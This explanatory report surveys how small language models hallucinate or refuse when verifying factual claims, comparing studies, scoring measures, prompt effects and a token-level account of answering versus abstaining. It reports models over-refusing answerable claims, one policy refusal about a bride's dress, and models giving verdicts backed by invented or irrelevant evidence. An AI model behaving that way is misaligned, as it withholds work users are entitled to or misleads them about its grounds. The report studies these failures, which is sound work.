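# Hallucination and refusal in small language models asked to verify factual claims, and what prompt design can do about them

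## What a verification question asks and how an answer can fail

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. Increasingly, that software is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A user gives the model a claim, asks whether it is correct, and gets a verdict with a sentence or two of reasons. Automation is attractive because it can check more claims than people can. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 400 fact-checking organisations together complete only about 110,000 checks a year.

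A model asked to verify a claim can fail in two main ways. It can hallucinate, which in fact-checking means presenting a wrong or unsupported verdict, or an invented justification, as fact. It can also refuse, which means replying without the true-or-false verdict the user asked for. It is hard to fix one failure without worsening the other, because a model that never refuses will give verdicts on claims it has no basis for judging, while refusing at the slightest doubt means withholding verdicts it could have given correctly.

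### Small models and their users

In this report, a small model has at most about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs on one ordinary machine. The versions people use for fact-checking are instruction-tuned, which means that after the initial training on raw text, developers trained them further on requests paired with good replies, so that they answer a question instead of continuing the text.

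The limit of 14 billion parameters is based on memory. With each parameter compressed to 4 bits, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes, which leaves room for a document and a prompt on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes, or on a laptop with 16. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes for its parameters alone. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test of software that detects private information, uses the same limit for local models. *LLMersion* (2026), a design for language learning at home, lists 0.8 gigabytes for a 1-billion-parameter model and 2 for a 3-billion-parameter one, and estimates that the electricity to run the laptop costs about one cent an hour.

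For comparison, *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running models locally, cites a price of $50 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) for a leading cloud model. A local model also works offline and does not send the user's text to a third party, which matters when checking claims in confidential material. However, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, which also depends on logs, disk security and telemetry.

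*Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) lists hardware and the expertise to maintain it among the costs of local models, and reports that the best large commercial models in related work beat local ones on every measure. Still, organisations often choose a model based on cost. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Truth* that those with few resources typically use the smaller models.

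### Two forms of the question

A verification question asks whether a stated claim, or some part of it, is correct. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers, describes the task as judging short, explicit claims, typically by comparing them with evidence from trusted sources. Some studies let the model answer only true or false, while others offer three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information.

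In the closed-book form, the model gets only the claim and must judge it from what it learned in training. For example, FEVER, a large collection of claims that its makers wrote from Wikipedia and checked against it, includes "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". The closed-book question is that sentence followed by "Is this true?" Qazi and colleagues tested nine models with this wording, "Is this false?" and "Is this true or false?", because ordinary users type questions like these.

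The evidence-supplied form gives the model a text to check the claim against, which narrows the task. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B (the B stands for billions of parameters). They gave each model a scientific claim and the five sentences from a source document that a search program had ranked as most relevant. Their prompt instructed the model to use only those sentences and no outside knowledge, and to answer "Support" if the evidence clearly supported the claim, "Contradict" if it clearly contradicted it, and "Not Enough Evidence" if it established neither. The model also had to pay close attention to numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately", and reply in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read.

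A verification question can be closed-book, where the model judges whether a claim is true, or evidence-supplied, where it judges whether a given text supports the claim. Because the text may be wrong, out of date or missing the relevant information, the correct verdict on the same claim can differ between the two forms, and a score on one may be a poor guide to the other. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a large model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 63 claims using the same prompt throughout and got 81% right with no evidence, 87% with the correct evidence and 38% with evidence found by an automatic search.

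The choice of labels also affects how an answer can fail. In the closed-book part of *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), the models had to pick "supports" or "refutes", so a model that didn't know the answer could only guess or break the format. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes that most evaluations of scientific reasoning also assume a definite answer, even when the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete.

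### Six outcomes for one claim

Suppose the model receives the Queen claim and a passage with numbered sentences. Sentence 1 says that Queen are a British rock band who formed in London. The replies below are invented examples.

| Outcome | A reply of this kind |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict | "True. Sentence 1 says so." |
| Wrong verdict | "False. Queen formed in Manchester." |
| Right verdict, invented reason | "True. Sentence 7 gives London as the birthplace of the band." (Sentence 7 is about something else.) |
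| Abstention | "There is not enough information to tell where the band formed." |
| Policy refusal | "I'm not able to assess claims about real people." |
| Reply that a program cannot parse | "Queen, one of the most successful groups of the" (the text breaks off) |

The invented reason is the hardest of these failures to notice because the label is right. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar failure with this same claim in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They deleted the sentence that supported the claim and asked Llama 3 8B again. The model still answered "support", but now cited sentence 7, which did not support the claim. Label accuracy, the usual score, counts such an answer as correct whenever the label is right. Deng and colleagues describe a stricter score that gives credit only if the model also picks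 out at least one sentence that annotators had marked as evidence. A closed-book test has no annotated sentences to compare with the model's reason, so an invented reason passes unless someone checks it.

Researchers disagree about what the word "hallucination" should cover. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from factual error, defining a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in front of it, whether or not the output is true. If a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but still a hallucination. Under the same definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The distinction is sound, but it is awkward to apply to closed-book verdicts because the relevant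 passage could be anywhere in the training data. Fact-checking studies mostly score verdicts against the truth or the supplied evidence, so the looser sense of "hallucination", which includes factual errors, fits what they measure.

Abstention and policy refusal look alike in a table of results, since neither contains a verdict. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, use "abstention" for both. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, separate them. Abstention in their sense turns on whether the model knows enough to answer, and a policy refusal on whether it ought to answer at all. The separation is worth keeping for anyone who writes prompts. A document can supply missing knowledge, but it has no obvious bearing on a subject that the model treats as off limits. (A rock band is an unlikely subject for a policy refusal. Vaccines or elections are better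 candidates.)

The Queen claim also makes more than one assertion. Changing London to Manchester makes the claim as a whole false, although the part about a British rock band is still true. Professional fact-checkers often label such claims "half true", but Saju and colleagues note that labels like this are themselves ambiguous. Qazi and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only claims rated simply true or false. But real claims are often mixed, and a prompt with two labels leaves the model to determine whether one false part makes the whole claim false.

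### When "not enough information" is the right answer

When evidence is supplied, the model has to judge whether that text settles the claim. While sentence 1 is in the passage, the evidence is sufficient, and "not enough information" is a false abstention. If sentence 1 is deleted and nothing else in the passage settles the claim, that answer becomes correct. Because the question is about the passage, this holds even though Queen did form in London and the model may well have that fact in its parameters.

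A passage may address only part of a compound claim. If it calls Queen a British rock band but doesn't mention where they formed, it supports half of the claim, and the correct answer for the whole claim is still "not enough information". If it states that they formed in Manchester, it refutes the claim, even if it doesn't address the rest.

Answer keys do not always follow this logic. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used labels based on each claim's whole source document, but showed the models only five sentences of it. For 94% of the 166 claims used for tuning, those five sentences included at least one marked as evidence. For the rest, a careful model may have had no usable evidence, yet its abstention would still be scored as a mistake. The opposite error is also possible. Deng and colleagues point out that annotators of collections like FEVER typically mark enough evidence to justify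 a label, not every sentence that could justify it. If an experimenter deletes the marked sentence but another one still settles the claim, a key that lists "not enough information" as the answer will mark a correct verdict wrong.

The closed-book case is less clear, because researchers cannot directly observe what a model knows. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), who worked with Qwen3 14B, note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a question can have a reference answer that the model cannot reliably produce. Declining such a question is not strictly a false abstention, but the common measures count it as one and so overstate false abstention. To test questions that a model should certainly decline, researchers can ask about things that no model could know. *PhantomBench* (2026), for instance, contains questions about concepts that do not exist.

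### Counting the outcomes

Wen and colleagues sort replies into five counts that determine most of the usual measures. For claims that have a definite answer, C is the number the model gets right, W the number it gets wrong and R the number it declines to judge. For claims that the available knowledge or evidence cannot settle, U is the number on which the model gives a verdict anyway and D the number it declines to judge. N is the total.

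In a hypothetical test, two models check the same 100 claims, all with definite answers. Model A gives a verdict on 90 and gets 54 right. Model B gives a verdict on 40 and gets 36 right. For now, we can treat every other reply as an abstention.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (C + W + U) / N | 90% | 40% |
| Selective accuracy | C / (C + W + U) | 60% | 90% |
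| Abstention-friendly accuracy | (C + R + D) / N | 64% | 96% |
| False abstention rate | R / (C + W + R) | 10% | 60% |
| Unsupported commitment rate | U / (U + D) | no value | no value |

B is well ahead on both kinds of accuracy, but A gives 54 correct verdicts to B's 36. A also makes 36 errors to B's 4. A's 18 extra correct verdicts therefore come with 32 extra errors, so A is better only if an error does less than 18/32, or about 56%, as much harm as a correct verdict does good.

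Terven and colleagues build this trade-off into their score with a threshold τ, set between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, an error scores −τ, and an abstention scores 0. Averaged over the 100 claims, A scores 0.54 − 0.90τ and B scores 0.36 − 0.40τ, so they tie at τ = 0.36. A leads by 0.315 to 0.26 at τ = 0.25, and B leads by 0.16 to 0.09 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.75, A scores −0.135, which is less than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every claim.

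A useful check on any measure is to apply it to a model that never gives a verdict. Such a model is useless, yet its abstention-friendly accuracy is 100%, higher than B's. Its selective accuracy is undefined, because there are no verdicts to divide by. Qazi and colleagues defend abstention-friendly accuracy for fields such as law and medicine, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. That seems reasonable as long as coverage is reported alongside it.

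Researchers disagree on how to count replies that a program cannot parse, and the choice can change all of these figures. Suppose A's ten missing verdicts were all broken JSON. Qazi and colleagues put every reply without an unequivocal verdict, including hedges such as "probably", into a class called "Other" and treat the whole class as abstention. Under that rule, the figures in the table stay the same. Terven and colleagues count empty or cut-off answers as errors, which would raise A's coverage to 100% and make both of its accuracies 54%. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, exclude invalid replies altogether. A's coverage would then be 100% of 90 claims, and both accuracies would be 60%.

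The table gives no unsupported commitment rate because every claim in it has an answer. If we add 20 claims with the deciding evidence removed, and both models decline as often as before, A gives a verdict on 18 of them and B on 8. Their unsupported commitment rates are then 90% and 40%. B's rate is lower because it declines 60% of the time whether or not the evidence is there, so the lower rate does not show that B is more careful.

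Wilcox and colleagues showed this pattern by giving eight large commercial models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. They asked each question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and always included an option to abstain. The models abstained on between 0% and 63% of the questions when the correct answer was available, and removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. Small models show some of the same tendency. In *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most on invented concepts, and they also tended to abstain more on real ones.

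## Which small models answer wrongly and which decline

A smaller model has room for fewer facts, and in most tests, though not all, it makes more mistakes on verification questions than a larger one. Yet when researchers compare two sizes of the same model family, the smaller model usually gives a verdict and the larger one is more likely to decline.

### Nine models judging from memory

Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B are small; the others are Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and four OpenAI models. All nine date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since replaced them, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact percentages.

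Every model judged the claims from memory. Three of the four prompts were plain questions ("Is this true?" and two variants) in the language of the claim. The fourth was a long English prompt that told the model to act as a professional fact-checker, follow ten steps, such as breaking complex claims into parts and considering whether a claim might be out of date, and reply in JSON with the label "True", "False" or "Other". The model was to use "True" or "False" only when absolutely certain. The table gives coverage, calculated from the number of definite verdicts in each condition. Because of its cost, o1-preview received only the fourth prompt.

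| Model | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" | "Is this true or false?" | Fact-checker prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67% | 65% | 74% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51% | 46% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |
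| o1-preview | not run | not run | not run | 72% |

Llama 2 7B gave a verdict on as many as 88% of the claims, and about 60% of its verdicts were correct. A program that answered "false" every time would have done about as well, because 59% of the claims were false. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o judged only 38% of the claims, but 89% of its verdicts were correct. Out of every 100 claims, Llama 2 7B therefore got roughly 53 right and 35 wrong, while GPT-4o got 34 right and 4 wrong.

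The fact-checker prompt gave every model its highest selective accuracy. It also raised coverage in the three small models, most of all in Mistral 7B, where coverage rose from 40% with "Is this false?" to 98%. This rise is unexpected because the prompt demands certainty. Qazi and colleagues suggest that small models over-interpret structured instructions and give a verdict when abstaining would be safer.

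Part of the rise may come from the answer format. Hedged replies to the plain questions counted as "Other", but the JSON field allowed only three values, which left no room for a hedge. The fourth prompt also switched to English for claims in other languages. Because the experiment made all these changes at once, it cannot show which one made the small models answer.

Qazi and colleagues use coverage as a stand-in for confidence because models report their own confidence unreliably and the probabilities of individual words are a poor measure of it in free-text answers. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people of low ability overrate themselves. But changing the prompt can move coverage from 40% to 98%, so it is hard to read coverage as a model's estimate of its own ability. It is safer to say that these small models answered readily.

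A capable model does not have to decline often. o1-preview, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, judged 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those. It cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, compared with less than 10 cents for Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B.

Saju and colleagues found a similar order in a larger collection of 61,514 claims in 30 languages, with a prompt that offered "no verdict" as a third label. Llama 3.1 8B declined 10% of the claims, Llama 3.1 70B declined 26% and GPT-4o declined 43%. When they did answer, GPT-4o was again the most accurate, at 73%, but Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than the 70B version, at about 63% compared with 55%.

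Size may not be the whole reason, because Saju and colleagues ran the 8B model on their own server and the 70B model through an online service. In a follow-up on claims from August 2024 to February 2025, they ran the 8B model both ways. The local copy, which they had compressed, declined much less often than the hosted one and was slightly less accurate (58% against 61% on claims about recent events). They list the local copy under the name of the version without instruction tuning. Unless that name is just shorthand, the lack of tuning might also explain some of the difference. Either way, a refusal rate measured through an online service may not carry over to a compressed copy on a laptop.

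### Languages and subjects

Changing the language affects coverage more than accuracy. When Qazi and colleagues asked plain questions, Llama 2 7B gave a definite verdict on 79% of English claims, 68% of Spanish ones and 45% of Hindi ones. Mistral 7B dropped from 72% in English to 21% in Hindi. Across models, selective accuracy was lower on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones, but by at most 4.3%. Qazi and colleagues see the lower coverage as useful caution with unfamiliar material. That is plausible, but their "Other" class also included irrelevant and nonsensical replies, which a model trained mostly on English might well produce in Hindi. Caution also varied between models. Llama 2 7B answered 82% of Portuguese claims with a selective accuracy of 63%, while GPT-4 answered 27% with a selective accuracy of 81%.

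The small models' response rates varied less by region than GPT-4's did. Given 1,000 claims relevant to the Global North and 1,000 relevant to the Global South, GPT-4 gave verdicts on 482 of the northern claims and 205 of the southern ones. Llama 2 7B gave verdicts on 958 and 872, and Mistral 7B on 984 and 979. Both small Llama 2 models had significantly lower selective accuracy on the southern claims, but they still answered most of them.

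Models should decline to verify claims about recent events, which their training data cannot cover. Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 declined 17% of older claims and 35% of newer ones, while GPT-4o declined 43% and 52%. The rates for the open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, changed less. However, Qazi and colleagues found that the small models they tested answered fewer of the claims that postdated the models' training.

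There is less evidence on how a claim's topic affects errors and refusals. Saju and colleagues report errors by topic only for GPT-3.5, and they don't report refusals by topic. GPT-3.5 got 37% of claims on the economy and environment wrong and 22% of those on health and pandemics. All five of their models were less accurate on claims that read as statements of fact than on claims that read as opinion (57% against 67% for Llama 3.1 8B), but refusal rates showed no consistent difference between the two.

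Models can also give policy refusals to claims that have nothing to do with vaccines or elections. In an example from Qazi and colleagues, Llama 2 70B responded to a claim that photographs show a bride in a revealing beaded dress by saying that it would not be appropriate to judge people's personal choices or appearance. The annotators put this reply in the same class as replies that lacked information. The published coverage figures do not separate the two, so it remains unknown how much of a small model's refusal rate comes from sensitive subjects.

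### With the evidence on the page

Closed-book tests don't separate what a model has stored from how readily it answers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reduced the effect of stored knowledge by giving every model the same evidence. The study used 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a collection in which annotators turned professional fact-checks into questions and sourced answers. Each claim came with usually eight passages, some containing the annotators' evidence and the rest taken from other claims on related topics. The model had to answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

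In the table, a correct "not enough information" answer counts towards the first column of figures but not as a definite verdict. The last two rows show procedures that call the 9B model several times.

| Model or procedure | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of definite verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
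| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five readings | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, "Tribunal" of several roles | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The 9B model judged 30 more claims correctly than the 27B model of the same family because the larger model declined more often. The 27B model answered "not enough information" 151 times, against 93 for the 9B model, including on 59 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported. The 9B model gave 35 more correct definite verdicts than the 27B model, but also 22 more wrong ones. If an abstention counts as neither good nor harmful, the larger model is the better choice only when a wrong verdict does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

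For example, the two models disagreed on a claim that a court had sentenced two named men to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model answered "supported" and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B model answered "not enough information", as did Gemma 4 31B. That answer is defensible because the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, but the correct answer according to the key was "supported".

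Pavlíček and colleagues warn against treating this as a rule about model size. They developed the prompt on the 9B model, and a different prompt might have suited the 27B model better. They also ran every model compressed to 4 bits, with written reasoning switched off. They cite earlier work on question answering with insufficient evidence, in which large models tended to answer and small ones to abstain.

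In another test, the 9B model read the same passages in five different orders, and the majority verdict won. This raised the total from 186 to 196, a gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7), but used about five times as many tokens.

The Tribunal divides the work among several calls. One call quotes passages for or against the claim, and a second looks for counter-evidence. A program checks that the quotations exist. An auditing call then states what each quotation establishes, without access to what it was supposed to show. The program bases its verdict only on quotations that the auditing call interprets the same way as the call that proposed them, and otherwise the Tribunal abstains. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which a single reading by the 9B model had judged correctly. The Tribunal worked better as a second opinion, where its verdicts replaced those of the single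 reading, which stood whenever the Tribunal abstained. The total then came to 195, about the same as the vote, with a similar amount of computation.

Pavlíček and colleagues also filled the roles with different models. The six arrangements, including the all-9B one, scored between 153 and 164, and the outcome depended mainly on the auditor. Given quotations from the same 9B proposers, a 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings and a 27B auditor accepted 68, so the larger model was also more cautious in this role. The biggest gain came when a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor corrected the 27B model's own verdicts, raising its score from 156 to 186. The 9B model alone gets the same score with a single reading.

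In the last condition, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. The all-9B Tribunal did so on 38, and a Tribunal with 9B proposers and a 27B auditor on 25. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the answer key, so some of the remaining passages may have been relevant, or the models may have answered from memory.

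Others were plain hallucinations. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one leftover passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The 9B Tribunal quoted that passage as evidence and returned "refuted".

Removing the evidence cut the 9B model's definite verdicts from 203 to 43 and the 27B model's from 146 to 21. Both models responded strongly to the change, so it seems a little harsh of Pavlíček and colleagues to conclude that the models did not separate the two situations and differed only in how often they decided. But the choice between the two does look like a trade-off, because the larger model gave 22 fewer definite verdicts without the evidence and 57 fewer with it.

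The quality of the evidence can matter more than any of this. In two earlier runs of 100 claims each, a 9B Qwen 3.5 model was given archived web pages found by a search program instead of the annotators' answers. It got 50 and 39 claims right, while answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 and 60 right.

### Two small models with the same score

Models of nearly the same size can also differ in how readily they decline. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models open questions about people, works and organisations drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical question asks for an overview of Robin Williams in about 200 words, including his occupation, place of birth and children. These questions don't ask models to verify claims, but they show how models respond at the limits of their knowledge. An automatic filter first picked out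 abstentions, then compared each remaining reply with a reference description of the subject and counted it as a hallucination if it differed too much from that description.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the description on 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. Robertson and colleagues infer from the equal match rates that the two models have the same amount of knowledge, and that Llama hallucinated less because it abstained more.

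The first half of that is open to doubt. Llama attempted only 69% of the questions and matched the description on 56% of its attempts, while Gemma attempted nearly all of them and matched on 40%. Either Llama was good at selecting questions it could answer, or it could answer more questions than Gemma and declined some of them. The filter also agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. Still, the two models' hallucination rates differed by almost 29 percentage points despite the same overall match rate, so a single accuracy figure reveals little about how often a model answers wrongly or declines.

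The two models hardly differed on finer details. Among replies that matched the description, a second check found about half of the requested facts missing or wrong for both models.

### Recalling a fact and checking it

Checking a fact ("Is Paris the capital of France?") is a different task from recalling it ("What is the capital of France?"). *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to check the facts before it could recall them, and further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than checking. A small model may therefore judge a claim correctly even though it could not have supplied the fact itself.

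When asked to verify a claim, a small model can also confirm one that is no longer true. After the researchers replaced an answer in the training data with a new one, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both answers on verification questions. Nothing in the training data stated that the old answer was now wrong. News coverage has a similar gap, since journalists reporting on a new office-holder seldom note that earlier articles are out of date.

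Davidson and colleagues then asked commercial models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Several models refused some of the open questions. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test (its exact size is undisclosed), refused most of those about the less widely reported data, which is sensible given that it got almost none right. But no model refused any verification questions. Nano accepted 49% of the true statements and rejected 29% of the false ones, for an average accuracy of 39%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. With more reasoning effort, it accepted more statements of both kinds, so it accepted 69% of the true ones but rejected only 17% of the false ones.

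This is probably partly because the verification prompt asked for "True" or "False". Small models did decline verification questions when Qazi and colleagues let them reply freely and when Saju and colleagues offered a "no verdict" label. But a model that declines open questions about a subject may still judge claims about it, and do so badly.

How hard a fact is to check also depends on the text around it. *OnionEval* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) used 3,356 yes-or-no questions about single facts on common subjects. Some of the false statements were easy to spot, such as one that aliens invented the Segway. When statements appeared without added context, size made little difference within the Llama family: Llama 3.2 3B scored 91%, Llama 3.1 8B 98% and Llama 3.1 70B 91%. Small models from different families varied more, with Gemma 2 9B scoring 94% and Qwen 2.5 7B only 50%.

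Sun and colleagues then placed the statements inside a short story about someone reading a book. Llama 3.1 70B still scored 89%, but Gemma 2 9B fell to 35% and Llama 3.1 8B to 0.15%. Sun and colleagues attribute the drops to weak reasoning about context, and report that asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly reduces them. However, their scoring counts any reply that doesn't answer the yes-or-no question as an error, so the accuracy figures don't distinguish wrong answers from failures to answer. They also cut replies off at 32 tokens. Random guessing would normally get about half the questions right, so a score of 0.15% suggests that nearly every reply either failed to answer or repeated one wrong label.

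### Size, family and setting

Comparing two sizes within one family removes some of the differences between models. The table gives the share of questions that each model declined.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging claims from memory, fact-checker prompt | Llama 2 7B: 12% | Llama 2 70B: 31% | Qazi and colleagues |
| Judging claims from memory, "no verdict" allowed | Llama 3.1 8B: 10% | Llama 3.1 70B: 26% | Saju and colleagues |
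| Judging claims with evidence | Qwen 3.5 9B: 31% | Qwen 3.5 27B: 50% | Pavlíček and colleagues |
| Open questions | Llama 3.1 8B: 31% | Llama 3.1 405B: 38% | Robertson and colleagues |
| Open questions | Qwen3 30B: 14% | Qwen3 235B: 8% | Robertson and colleagues |
| Open questions | GPT-oss 20B: 56% | GPT-oss 120B: 39% | Robertson and colleagues |
| Open questions | GPT-5 Mini: 50% | GPT-5: 10% | Robertson and colleagues |

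The larger model declined more often than the smaller one in all three pairs on verification questions, but less often in three of the four pairs on open questions. The belief that small models refuse more may therefore come from experience with open questions. A likely reason for the difference is that a model that doesn't know the answer to an open question has to invent one or decline. A verification question needs only a one-word answer, which any model can supply, so a model that lacks the knowledge is more likely to give a wrong verdict.

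Model family explains some differences in behavior that size does not, but it is an unreliable guide. Llama 3.1 8B abstained about twelve times as often as Gemma 2 9B on the same kind of open question. In the evidence test, however, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B behaved almost alike, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Qwen 3.5 27B had less in common with the 9B model in its own family.

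The setting appears to affect refusal more than model size or family does. Changing the prompt moved Mistral 7B's coverage by 58 percentage points, while the most and least decisive models differed by 31 to 46 points on each of the plain questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined 10% of claims in one study and 31% of open questions in another. No experiment here varied size, family and prompt together, so this ranking rests on comparing separate studies. The ranking may well be different for accuracy, because no prompt tested by Qazi and colleagues brought Llama 2 7B anywhere near GPT-4o's selective accuracy.

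## How a model comes to answer or decline

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and the first token often settles whether the reply will contain an answer. The model usually answers after "Yes" and abstains after "Unfortunately". Researchers can therefore study the choice after the model has read the prompt but before it writes anything.

### From the prompt to the first word

After processing the prompt, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. If one token scores g points more than another, it is e^g times as likely to come next. In the simplest setting, the software picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. No separate step checks whether the model has the knowledge to answer. The model starts to abstain only if a token that begins an abstention scores higher than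 every token that begins an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues measure this competition with what they call the commit-abstain margin. They divide the vocabulary into an abstention set and a commitment set. The abstention set contains 17 tokens that open replies such as "I don't know" or "Cannot be determined", among them "I", "Cannot", "Unclear" and "Unfortunately". The commitment set contains all other tokens, including "Yes" and "No". The margin is the highest score in the commitment set minus the highest score in the abstention set. The model is about to answer when the margin is positive and about to abstain when it is negative.

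Suppose a user gives the model the passage about Queen and asks whether it supports the claim that the band formed in London. The scores below are invented. In the last column, the user has deleted the sentence that mentions London.

| First token | Score with full passage | Score with sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| "The" | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| "I" (as in "I cannot tell") | 14.0 | 15.0 |
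| "Unfortunately" | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Margin | 18.0 − 14.0 = +4.0 | 15.5 − 15.0 = +0.5 |

With the full passage, "Yes" is about 55 times as likely as "I". Deleting the supporting sentence reduces this ratio to 1.6, but "Yes" is still more likely, and the model gives that answer without evidence.

The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that began as answers and changed course partway through.

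### How well the margin separates the questions

Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin for ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They used three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions are about unsolved problems or future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they are questions whose accompanying passage does not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several facts, and the unanswerable ones are missing a document that contains one of those facts.

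The researchers measured how well the margin separates the two kinds of question using AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly drawn unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 (Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0) to 0.913 (Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue). So before the model writes a word, its scores already contain information about whether the question is answerable.

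However, a high AUROC requires only that the margin be lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, not that it be negative, so the invented Queen example would count as a success. On average, the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% for Qwen 3.5 9B and 41% for Gemma 3 4B), and these cases are unsupported commitments. The opposite failure, a negative margin on an answerable question, was about as common, at roughly 29%.

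Models that separate answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well can still differ greatly in how often they decline. Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue and Ministral 3 14B on SQuAD 2.0 had almost the same AUROC, 0.875 and 0.862. But Llama declined 74% of the answerable questions and answered 2% of the unanswerable ones, while Ministral declined 5% and answered 52%. Llama switched from answering to abstaining too early, and Ministral switched too late. The balance can also change between datasets for the same model. On KUQ, Llama 3.1 8B declined 29% of the answerable questions and answered 35% of the unanswerable ones. Raising or lowering all the abstention scores by the same amount would reduce one failure and increase the other.

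### Early commitment and late correction

The margin is a sum of many small contributions. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a block called an MLP, which processes that information further. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the final scores. If we hold one rescaling step fixed, each component's contribution to the margin is a single number, positive if it pushes the model toward answering and negative if it pushes the model toward abstaining.

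In one of the researchers' examples, Llama 3.2 3B had to say whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark treats this as an unsolved research problem, but the model answered "Yes", with a margin of +7.94. The 20 components that the researchers list contributed +12.62 and −8.09, and the rest of the model added 3.41. A single MLP block in layer 19, about two-thirds of the way up, contributed +8.27. Blocks in layers 21 and 27 pushed back with −2.29 and −2.73, which was not enough. Without the block in layer 19, the sum would have been −0.33 and the model would have abstained, although in practice removing a block also changes what all the later ones do. (The example is not ideal, since "yes" seems a fairly reasonable answer to the question.)

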